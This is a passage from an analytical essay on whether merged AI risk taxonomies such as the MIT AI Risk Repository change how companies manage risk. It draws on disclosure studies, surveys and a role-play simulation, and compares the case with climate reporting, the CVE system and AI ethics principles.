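| Power centralization | No | No | No |
| False information | Partly | Yes | No |

A developer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, and delay its release if it does. No test of a single model will reveal that companies are racing one another or that a few of them are becoming too powerful. The lists for developers therefore seem to be based on what a developer can test for and act on, as well as on severity. That is a reasonable way to assign work to developers, but someone else then has to take responsibility for the risks left out. For power centralization, that could be a competition authority.

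None of these lists appears to come from the Repository. NIST published its profile a month before the Repository's launch, after consulting a public working group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published the first versions of their frameworks by May 2024. The EU's code is more recent, but the preamble to the AI Act, which lawmakers approved before the launch, already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control.

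The code's drafters could have used another broad review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which came out while they were working and was intended to help policymakers set priorities. It covers environmental harm, structural discrimination, governance failures and loss of control, among other risks. Of these four, only loss of control is on the code's list. If the drafters did start from this taxonomy, they made most of their choices by leaving risks out, and the taxonomy could not have shown them which ones to omit.

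A short list doesn't guarantee good risk management. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Words such as "severe" often had no measurable meaning, so it would be hard to tell when a company had exceeded its own limit. Vague wording matters more now that California requires large developers to publish such frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework.

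The Repository could still help the people who write short lists. For each of its 24 subdomains that they don't include, they could record whether they left it out because they can't test for it, because it is another body's job, or because they think it is unlikely. A regulator could then challenge the reasons, which is harder when a framework doesn't mention a risk. This check would catch only risks that somebody has already described, and most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown ones.

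## Do companies manage AI risks differently?

Outsiders can rarely watch a company manage the risks of its AI systems, so researchers often study what companies publish. In *Unmitigated?*, a report dated October 2026, the MIT team checked whether 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge the 24 risks in the Repository, and found that most acknowledge few or none. This finding can't show whether the Repository has changed how companies manage risk.

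### How the team read 539 documents

The team selected the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. It collected an annual report from each, plus any sustainability reports, AI principles and policies that discussed AI risks, 539 documents in total. It also invited 173 of the companies to submit corrections, and 16 replied.

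Software searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "deepfake" and "algorithmic bias", and extracted about 7,000 passages. A language model labelled each passage with the risks it mentioned. A human reviewer then looked at the evidence and decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A single official statement recognizing that a risk exists or is relevant was enough, even if the company described no response.

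To check the labels, people independently coded a sample of 500 passages. Their results are also some of the best evidence so far on whether people apply the Repository's categories consistently, and that evidence is mixed. On whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, pairs of human coders had kappas between 0.43 and 0.72. The team measured agreement on which risks a passage acknowledged using Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of distinct labels either used. If one coder labels a passage "discrimination" and "privacy" and the other labels it only "discrimination", the similarity is 1/2. Pairs of coders averaged between 0.48 and 0.64.

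A passage can mention several risks, which makes a perfect match harder. Still, people working on the same study often chose different labels. Two hospitals that had never discussed how to label risks would probably agree less often.

### What the companies acknowledged

The 100 largest companies acknowledged an average of about three of the 24 risks, and 32% acknowledged none. Among the largest 1,000, the team estimates that 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. This estimate counts each randomly drawn company nine times because it represents nine companies in its size range.

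The first five risks in this table made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Experts in the team's Delphi study rated the other four, together with weapons and cyberattacks, as the most severe.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 19% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 12% |
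| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 11% |
| False information | 16% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Under 1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 1% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% |

Across the 23 risks the team compared, the rank correlation between a risk's severity and how often companies acknowledged it was −0.16. A value of 1 would mean that companies acknowledged the most severe risks most often, and −1 that they acknowledged them least often. The team calls the two uncorrelated, but the confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a moderate negative relationship or a weak positive one is also possible. The experts also gave the most severe risks very similar scores, so their ranking is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

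"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the one severe risk that many companies acknowledge, but the 35% may consist largely of ordinary warnings about hacking, since most large companies have computers that criminals might attack. The category includes both a bank that warns investors about AI-written malware and a developer that warns about engineered pandemics.

The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Of these, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination but only 2 (15%) acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will act against people's goals or values. The gap is striking because these companies are in the best position to address misalignment. However, the sample includes only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The team also excluded model cards, where developers commonly publish the results of pre-release tests, according to the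 *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer could therefore describe its misalignment tests in a model card and still be counted as not acknowledging the risk.

Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge a risk if their sector was more vulnerable to it. Experts in the Delphi study rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the share of companies that acknowledged the risk. Even so, companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time. Technology and media companies may explain part of this pattern. The experts considered their sector among the most vulnerable to most risks, and these companies also mention more AI risks in general, with those in the top 100 averaging about seven risks each.

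### Why these figures can't show an effect

The risks a company mentions may differ from the ones it manages. In the study, 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three described a safeguard without acknowledging a risk. The team had planned to match each safeguard to the risk it addressed, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail.

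The headline finding that 32% of companies acknowledged no AI risk may also be slightly too harsh. *Unmitigated?* cites an earlier study of US companies' annual filings, which found that they mostly discuss legal and competitive concerns about AI. The Repository has no subdomain for the cost of complying with a new AI law, or for losing customers to a rival with better AI. A company that warned its investors only about these could therefore be counted as acknowledging no AI risk. These concerns are a poor substitute for concern about patients or the public, but they are AI risks from the company's point of view. Credo AI found the same gap and added business risks that academic lists had left out.

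The study lacks both comparisons needed to tell whether the Repository made any difference. The first is a comparison over time. If 20% of the largest 1,000 companies had acknowledged an AI risk before the Repository's launch in 2024, the low figure of 38% by early 2026 would be a sign of rapid improvement. If the earlier figure was 45%, companies would have become less open. Nobody knows which is closer, because the team measured acknowledgement only once.

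Even if a rise were known, it could have other causes. The study of US filings found that companies were increasingly disclosing AI risks, and companies are also using more AI. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% to 42% between January and August 2026, according to the US Census Bureau. To separate the Repository's influence from these trends, researchers would need to compare companies that use it with similar companies that don't. The study of filings doesn't record which companies use it.

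So the results are a baseline, as the team says, not evidence that the Repository failed. A later study could repeat the measurement.

The same team listed the risks, helped rank them by severity and then measured companies against both the list and the ranking. Using the same headings throughout is practical, but if a heading is too broad or a business risk is missing, the comparison will have the same fault, and the study has no independent measure that would reveal it. The team also recommends that companies report on a standard set of AI risks, for which its own taxonomy is an obvious candidate. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the MIT group's other funders are among the companies studied. The team says none of them influenced the results, and it has published its data and code so others can check the coding.

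The recommendation has three tiers. All large companies would report on a few risks that affect nearly everyone, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. They would add the risks their sector is vulnerable to, and then those their role makes them responsible for. A bank would report on fraud, and on multi-agent risks if it deployed AI systems. Companies would also have to state which safeguard addresses which risk. This would give a merged list some of the authority it now lacks, though the team's evidence that such reporting can change behavior comes from climate disclosure.

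### Which frameworks companies use

Surveys can ask companies about practices that they don't publish. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual report on AI, reports that in 2025, 60% of respondents named the EU's data-protection law, GDPR, as an influence on how organizations handle AI responsibly. Fewer named ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI (36%), or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (33%). The share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year.

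These influences are a law, a standard and a government agency's framework. Companies can be fined for breaking the law and certified under the standard. None of the published surveys appears to give a figure for the Repository. Companies may still use it indirectly. For example, a Credo AI customer might work through risks copied from the Repository and truthfully answer in a survey that her company follows NIST.

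Surveys also disagree widely about how common frameworks are, mainly because they ask about different things. AAA-ICDR's *The AI Governance Gap* surveyed 500 senior lawyers and executives at organizations with revenues of at least $100 million. Nearly nine in ten organizations had a formal framework for governing AI, but only about one in five said it worked. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* says that 10% of about 3,000 companies publicly commit to following a governance framework. A company can have an internal policy without publicly committing to an outside framework. The one-in-five figure is more worrying than the 10% when judging whether lists improve risk management, although it measures respondents' opinions of their own programs.

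Interviews show more about how companies use a framework. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build or manage AI systems in industry. In the older studies, staff had often never heard of the tools researchers showed them, and many had never tested a system for unfairness. Since 2023, more staff have reported using such tools routinely, and some have adapted NIST's framework or public checklists to their own procedures.

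One study in the review comes close to showing an effect at the third level, changing which risks people find. Practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a design guide for AI products, had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. The guidebook isn't a risk taxonomy, and the study didn't compare these practitioners with others who lacked it. But their account makes it more plausible that a written prompt can help people at work as well as in experiments.

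The review also gives examples of more material leading to worse work. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which ones suited their system, then used the results to argue that the system was fair. Someone who just wants to tick every box on a form could misuse a long list of risks in the same way.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give work on responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. In finance, human resources and health care, organizations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. It is less certain that companies have made progress than that they face obstacles, because most of the papers drew on interviews with different people at different companies. Those who agree to talk about responsible AI are also likely to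 be the ones who care about it. In one exception, researchers interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too thought people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

### From a framework to a decision

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, looked for the point at which a framework stops having an effect. They chose NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which many organizations know but fewer seem to put into practice. They had GPT-5.5 play four people at a lender instead of observing a company. The four were a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and the "system owner" responsible for the AI system day to day.

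Each simulated employee had to apply the framework to either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant that helps staff assess applications. For each system there were three problems: a rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disadvantage for a legally protected group, and staff who had gradually come to rely too much on the system. A language model scored the 120 responses, five for each combination of conditions.

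All 120 responses got full marks for turning the framework into tasks that suited the role. They differed in whether they connected those tasks to people with authority. To score well on this, a response had to include a way for the warning to reach someone who could make changes, and for the resulting decision to reach the people who would carry it out.

| Simulated role | Suitable tasks | Strong connection to authority |
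|---|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Business-line executive | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Only 22 of the 120 responses described a plausible way to reduce risk, 17 for the scoring model and 5 for the assistant. Someone can monitor the scoring model's error rates and adjust its thresholds. The assistant's risks come partly from how staff use it, so fixing the software may not be enough. None of the 20 responses about staff relying too much on the assistant earned full marks for reducing the risk. A hospital could have the same difficulty with nurses who stop questioning a triage tool.

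No real organization took part, so the scores reflect how one language model plays these roles. Some of the findings also follow from the setup. An executive has authority by definition, so a model playing one will predictably say it will use that authority. Simons and Broniatowski warn against concluding that executives reason better. They also report that no response reduced risk without a strong connection to authority. But their instructions defined risk reduction as a step beyond useful governance, which itself depended on that connection, so the scoring made this result very likely.

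The perfect scores for suitable tasks are the least realistic part of the simulation. As Simons and Broniatowski point out, the simulated staff knew exactly who in the company could decide what, while real employees often don't. The simulation is best read as a detailed hypothesis that the person who notices a risk usually can't stop the system, and the person who can stop it may never hear about the risk in terms that lead to a decision. The complaints about weak organizational support in Deng and colleagues' review come from real companies and fit this hypothesis. If it is right, adding more categories to a system owner's form won't help much unless somebody with the power to act on it reads the form.

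### Whether the practices themselves work

A company might act on a list and still choose a safeguard that does little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that AI risk management works, even at the most closely watched companies. Twelve developers published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025. As of February 2026, outsiders had done little to check whether developers followed these frameworks, and no standard outside audit existed. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some better than others. Laws requiring such frameworks were too new to assess.

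The report also finds too little evidence on how far companies, particularly small and medium-sized ones, can reduce AI risks in practice. This limits what any study of the Repository can establish. If researchers showed that companies order more tests when they have the list, for example, they couldn't assume that more tests mean less harm. They would have to measure harm too, or at least show that the tests found faults that the company then fixed.

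### How to isolate the effect of a merged list

A simple first step would be to extend the MIT study to earlier years. Large companies' annual reports from 2022 and 2023 are still available, and the team could apply the same search terms and coding rules to them. If researchers also found out which companies had used the Repository, they could compare how much disclosures changed among users and non-users. But companies that adopt a risk list probably care more about AI risks than those that don't, so their disclosures might have improved anyway. The study would also still measure only what companies say about how they manage AI risks.

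A randomized field study would solve the first problem, and access to internal records would solve the second. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 papers they reviewed, so even a small experiment would add a good deal to the evidence.

Researchers can't keep companies from using a free website, but they can randomly choose which ones to encourage. They would offer half of the companies a workshop on using the 24 subdomains to review an AI system. The other half would be offered a workshop of the same length on the framework they already use, so that extra attention to risk could not explain a difference between the groups. The researchers would then compare all the companies in the two groups, whether or not they used the subdomains.

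Suppose 60% of the encouraged companies use the Repository, and 10% of the others find it on their own. A year later, 30% of the encouraged companies have changed an AI system or its use in response to a newly identified risk, compared with 20% of the others. The difference between the groups is 10 percentage points, but only half of the companies used the list because of the workshop. The effect on those companies is therefore:

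effect of using the list = (30% − 20%) / (60% − 10%) = 20 percentage points

This works only if the workshop has no effect except through the list, which is another reason to give the comparison group one.

Detecting a 10-point difference between the groups would take about 600 companies, 300 in each group, by the formula used earlier for sample sizes. Recruiting that many may be unrealistic. Only 16 of the 173 companies that MIT emailed replied, and if companies joined this study at the same rate, researchers would have to approach about 6,500. It may be easier to persuade a few very large companies to take part and randomize their AI projects instead, since a big bank or technology company might review hundreds in a year. But colleagues talk, so people on some of the comparison projects would pick up ideas from the list, and its effect would look smaller than it is.

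A second random assignment could test whether lists help only when someone has the authority to act on them. Half of the projects in each group would have a named manager who must respond in writing to every serious risk and can stop the release.

| | Usual approval process | Named manager who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Existing framework | A | B |
| Merged list | C | D |

If projects in group C make more useful changes than those in group A, the list helps even under the usual process. If C is no better than A but D is better than B, the list helps only when somebody can act on it. If B and D both do well and hardly differ, the benefit comes from the manager rather than the list. Comparing the list's effect with and without the manager takes about four times as many projects as measuring an average effect of the same size, so a study with a few hundred projects could detect only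 a large difference.

The records would need to show when people thought of each risk. Before the workshop, each project team would write down the risks it already knew about. Researchers would then note which risks the team added, which of those led to a test, a safeguard, a delay or a cancellation, and who made the decision. As in the proposed purchasing experiment, specialists who didn't know which group a project was in would judge whether each change was worthwhile.

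Interviews could fill in what the records leave out. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, based on risks from IBM's Atlas. Researchers asked each developer to describe one risk they had tried to reduce, including its causes, its consequences and the controls used against each. The same questions would help show whether a change in a field study came from the list, a customer's complaint or a new law.

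Researchers outside the MIT team should run the study and publish their plan in advance. The companies would have to agree beforehand to let the researchers publish anonymized results, even if the list makes no difference. Otherwise, companies could withhold disappointing results, and the published ones would have the same bias as testimonials.

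## What happened when other fields merged competing frameworks?

Other fields had competing frameworks long before AI risk did, and some have had decades to learn what merging them achieves. Climate reporting and software security now have standards that thousands of organizations use. Merging achieved less in AI ethics, where dozens of guidelines used similar but vague language, a problem closer to the Repository's.

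### Climate reporting

Early corporate reports on climate change were voluntary, and *Unmitigated?* describes their formats and language as inconsistent. Several nonprofits offered competing ways to write the reports. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sent companies a questionnaire, while the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board each wrote standards.

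In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the task force recommended that companies disclose 11 items under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees accounting standards used in more than 100 countries, then created a board for sustainability standards. In 2022 the foundation absorbed the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the organization that owned the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board's work. In 2023 the new board published two international standards that built on the TCFD's recommendations, and the task force disbanded.

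This merger removed some competitors because their owners agreed to join. Even so, the EU wrote its own climate reporting standards, and large companies may have to deal with both systems. The Repository's team has no such agreement with the owners of its 74 documents.

The international standards provide a common format, but many companies don't have to use it. The standards bind a company only if its government adopts them, although *Unmitigated?* calls them mandatory. Governments have moved in different directions. Singapore and California passed laws that require carbon reporting, according to *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024), and California's largest companies have to start in 2026. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a national climate rule in 2024 but stopped defending it in court a year later. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit their reporting law to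 companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

### What the UK reporting law changed

The best-known evidence that climate reporting changes behavior comes from a UK law that took effect in October 2013 and required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about a hundred listed companies in other EU countries, using each company's total direct emissions from its European industrial sites from 2009 to 2018. It subtracted the change in the second group's emissions from the change in the first group's to remove trends that affected both equally. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% more than the others, with no significant change in profit margins.

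The UK law came almost four years before the TCFD's recommendations and ten years before the international standards, so neither can have caused the 8%. But *Unmitigated?* cites this result as the last stage of a sequence in which voluntary reports led to a common framework, the framework led to mandates, and mandates changed what companies did.

The law let companies use any "robust and accepted methods" of calculation and encouraged them to use data they already collected for other regulators. It also revealed little new information about direct emissions, because anyone could already look up each site's emissions in a public EU register, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies already took part in CDP's voluntary scheme.

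The law changed where the number appeared and who was responsible for it. Investors no longer had to trace dozens of factories back to their owner, because the annual report gave one total. The board had to approve the report, an auditor had to review it, and directors could be fined for failing to take reasonable steps to comply. Downar and colleagues think this exposed companies to pressure from customers, employees and investors. They cite a similar result from the United States, where mine safety improved after a law required companies to include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, even though the regulator already published them.

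This suggests that the mandate mattered more than the format. However, companies already shared a unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts different gases to a common scale. A mandate might have done much less without it. To separate the effect of the mandate from that of the format, researchers would have to compare companies that must all report in one format with companies that must report but can choose their own.

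The size of the effect is also uncertain. Downar and colleagues estimated it at 14% to 18% in an earlier version of their paper, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, found about 16% for the same law. Downar and colleagues' published paper has better data than Jouvenot and Krueger's, because inspectors had verified each site's emissions. But a company can reduce its direct emissions by closing its own generator and buying electricity, which moves some of the pollution to a power plant. The law also introduced other environmental reporting duties, and Downar and colleagues can't rule out that these contributed. Bauckloh et al. (2022) say that whether disclosure lowers emissions is still under discussion.

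The comparison with AI fails mainly because AI risks have no common unit like the tonne. A tonne from a steel mill counts the same as a tonne from a cement works, and totals can be compared from year to year to see whether they fall. A company required to report on "overreliance and unsafe use" could write a paragraph about staff training and reuse it every year. MIT's proposal for standardized AI risk disclosure would need measures specific to each use. Hospitals, for instance, could report how many urgent patients out of every thousand their triage tools ranked as routine. That figure would help compare hospitals, but no one could add it to a bank's losses from fraud.

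### One number for each software flaw

In 1998, a phone-book program called phf, which ran on web servers, had a flaw that let attackers run their own commands. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) lists twelve organizations that each used a different name for it. Researchers at Purdue University called it "http_escshellcmd", and the Bugtraq mailing list called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". According to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), administrators who weren't sure which flaw a tool had found couldn't apply the right fix.

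MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical work for the US government, had trouble combining the results of its own security tools. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes a search for flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files. One tool ran 13 checks, one database had 20 entries and another had 4, and nobody could say how many different flaws there were. The paper proposed a public list that would give every known flaw one name. MITRE launched the list in September 1999 as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with 321 entries.

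Mann and Christey decided not to classify the flaws. They pointed out that chemists had a list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in the periodic table. People could use a plain list to communicate while they argued about categories. In *The nomenclature process in other fields*, a participant named Mike (1999) told the planning group that "a taxonomy is more than we want to do". The Repository's team, by contrast, created categories but did not merge duplicate entries.

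#### Why a flaw is easier to name than a risk

A software flaw exists in a particular program, and usually in particular versions. If two experts disagree whether they have found the same flaw, they can try the attack on the same version and see whether the same fix stops it. CVE's editorial board used tests like this. A member could vote to accept an entry if, for example, the software's maker had acknowledged the flaw or the member had reproduced it.

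Even then, people could disagree about what counts as one flaw. Under the board's rule, two flaws shared an entry if they were of the same type and in the same version of a program. They got separate entries if they were of different types, or if one affected a version that the other didn't. The board revised this rule and a related one for a year and a half before settling on wording that different analysts could apply consistently. The board also had about 15 other rules.

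Insecure settings were harder because the danger of an open service or a short password depends on the system and the organization's policy, and because analysts can describe the problem narrowly or broadly. By 2002, MITRE had received about 8,400 older reports from other organizations' databases and had set aside 1,100 for further study, many because they involved settings.

Most of the Repository's headings are more like the settings than the flaws. "Overreliance and unsafe use", for example, depends on the tool, the staff and how busy the hospital is. Nobody can reproduce it on a test machine or remove it with a single fix.

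#### Why companies adopted the list

A month after the launch, the security-software developer Marcus Ranum wrote that he probably wouldn't have his team add CVE names to its product "unless there's a huge demand for it" (quoted in a reply by Doty, 1999, *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*). He thought the list was too basic and said his team would have to add more than 500 items to it first.

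MITRE made CVE easy to adopt and gave companies several reasons to do so. It invited competing vendors onto the editorial board, where they helped write the entries. Companies could keep their own names for flaws as long as customers could also search by CVE name. MITRE left out severity ratings and instructions for fixing flaws, partly to avoid competing with companies that sold this information. Organizations that contributed their databases received a table matching their entries to CVE's, along with a list of flaws they had missed. NIST recommended that federal agencies buy CVE-compatible products whenever possible, and trade magazines began to treat CVE support as a desirable feature.

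Martin and colleagues count 15 products in October 1999 whose makers intended to support the names, and 81 by May 2002. No law required anyone to use the names.

The list also let buyers compare tools. In *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, Baker, Christey and colleagues (1999) matched two security tools to a draft list of 663 flaws and found that one covered 30% and the other 41%. Such comparisons had previously been extremely slow. They can have a third-level effect, since a buyer who sees which flaws one tool misses can use a second tool to look for them. Neither paper measures whether attacks became less common.

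#### Money and volume

The US government has always been CVE's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, which proposes that other countries help fund and govern a successor. The risk of relying on one funder became obvious in April 2025, when MITRE disclosed that its CVE contract was about to expire. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025). CISA official Matt Hartman later blamed contract administration and denied that there had been a funding shortage. Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract and that the program now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget.

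The number of flaws is a harder problem. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

NIST runs a separate database that adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. NIST (2026) reports that it processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 it has routinely added details only to entries that meet its priority criteria, and it has taken most of its backlog off the schedule. At a conference that month, NIST's Harold Booth said "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March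 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Some CVE entries are fictitious. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 entries from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. They had still reached the US government's official database. In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of entries. The plan suggests metrics such as how often records need correcting, but *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it sets no targets or deadlines.

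A security team also can't work out what to fix first from good names alone. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, which would be roughly 1,400 of this year's entries. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that teams need to know which flaws attackers are using, which of their own machines are exposed and how much damage an attack would do. A hospital using the Repository has the same problem, and it also doesn't know exactly what each entry refers to.

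### AI ethics principles

Before researchers began merging lists of AI risks, they merged lists of AI principles. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) grouped the contents of 84 documents from companies, governments and other organizations under 11 principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, but no principle appeared in all of them. Documents that used the same word often differed on what it meant, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice, which is another example of the jingle fallacy.

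*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) reduced 47 principles from six documents to five: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", meaning that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) found eight themes in 36 documents. The field therefore had separate lists of five, eight and eleven common principles.

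Governments also agreed on lists of AI principles. Forty-two countries supported the OECD's principles at their launch in 2019, and all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a longer recommendation in 2021. Governments agree more easily on fairness in general than on which hiring software is unfair and who should pay to test it.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on whether a written code changes what developers decide. In it, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical decision to make. Some participants first saw the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and were told to consider it. The others did not see the code. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any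 scenario.

The single instruction in Braz and colleagues' code-review experiment worked much better than the code of ethics McNamara and colleagues tested, perhaps because it redirected programmers who had been thinking about something else. McNamara and colleagues' scenarios already presented people with an ethical choice, so the code may have had little to add. If so, a code of ethics might be more useful in ordinary work, where nobody points out that a decision has an ethical side. McNamara and colleagues' participants also made hypothetical decisions after a brief look at the code, so the experiment provides little evidence about a company that trains its staff on a code and disciplines those who break it. The code wasn't a merged list of AI principles, though it was about as general as one.

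Lawmakers later turned some of the principles into duties. The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites seven principles from a 2019 expert group, which it describes as non-binding. The Act's articles are much more specific. For example, the makers of a chatbot must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it's obvious. The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Lawmakers could reuse a definition more directly than a principle because they needed a definition to settle which products the law covers.

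Of the three cases, ethics principles are the closest to AI risk lists in breadth, but the comparison may be too pessimistic because some risk categories describe a failure that someone can test for rather than an aim. For a hospital using a triage tool, "unequal performance across groups" at least suggests comparing the tool's error rates across patient groups, whereas "justice" doesn't specify what to measure.

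### What the successful mergers had in common

| | Climate reporting | CVE | AI ethics principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people share | Tonnes of emissions and a set format | One name per flaw | Broad principles |
| Who maintains it | IFRS Foundation | MITRE, paid by the US government | Several organizations, each with its own list |
| Why others use it | Laws and investors | Customers and government buyers | Reputation |
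| Measured effect | About 8% lower emissions, from a mandate that predates the common format | Easier comparison of tools; effect on attacks not measured | None detected in an experiment with a similar code |

Both successful standards have an owner with a continuing duty to maintain them. CVE shows that this can cost millions and that a list can still quickly fall behind. The Repository has an owner too, but its twice-yearly updates depend on a university group's funding. That may be enough to maintain 24 headings that change slowly, but it wouldn't be enough for a list of every known fault in every AI model.

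Precise units also matter. Two accountants can check a figure in tonnes, and two engineers can check whether they have found the same flaw. If a regulator required hospitals to use the Repository's headings without a similar check, their reports might look comparable when they aren't.

People also need a reason to use a merged framework. The most obvious reason is a legal requirement, but CVE spread without one because customers wanted tools that worked together, and vendors could meet that demand while keeping their own names for vulnerabilities. The Repository could spread the same way if other auditing firms followed Eticas and linked their own categories to MIT's, but there is little sign so far that clients or government buyers insist on such links.

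These conditions come from only three cases, and the two successes are well known partly because they succeeded. Other mergers may have had a funded owner and precise units and still failed without anyone writing about them. The conditions are more useful as a list of likely obstacles than as instructions for a successful merger.

Someone who wanted to copy CVE more closely would start with specific failures instead of broad risks. An entry might record that a particular version of a model reveals an email address when given a single example of such a leak. Others could repeat the test to confirm the failure, and a hospital could check whether its vendor uses that version. Identifying these failures would still be harder than identifying software flaws. A model can give different answers to the same request, so an entry would need a failure rate and the exact test that produced it. Developers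 also change models that customers use over the internet, sometimes without a new version number, and retraining may make a failure rarer without removing it. Each change would require new tests to update the rate, and somebody would have to pay for them.
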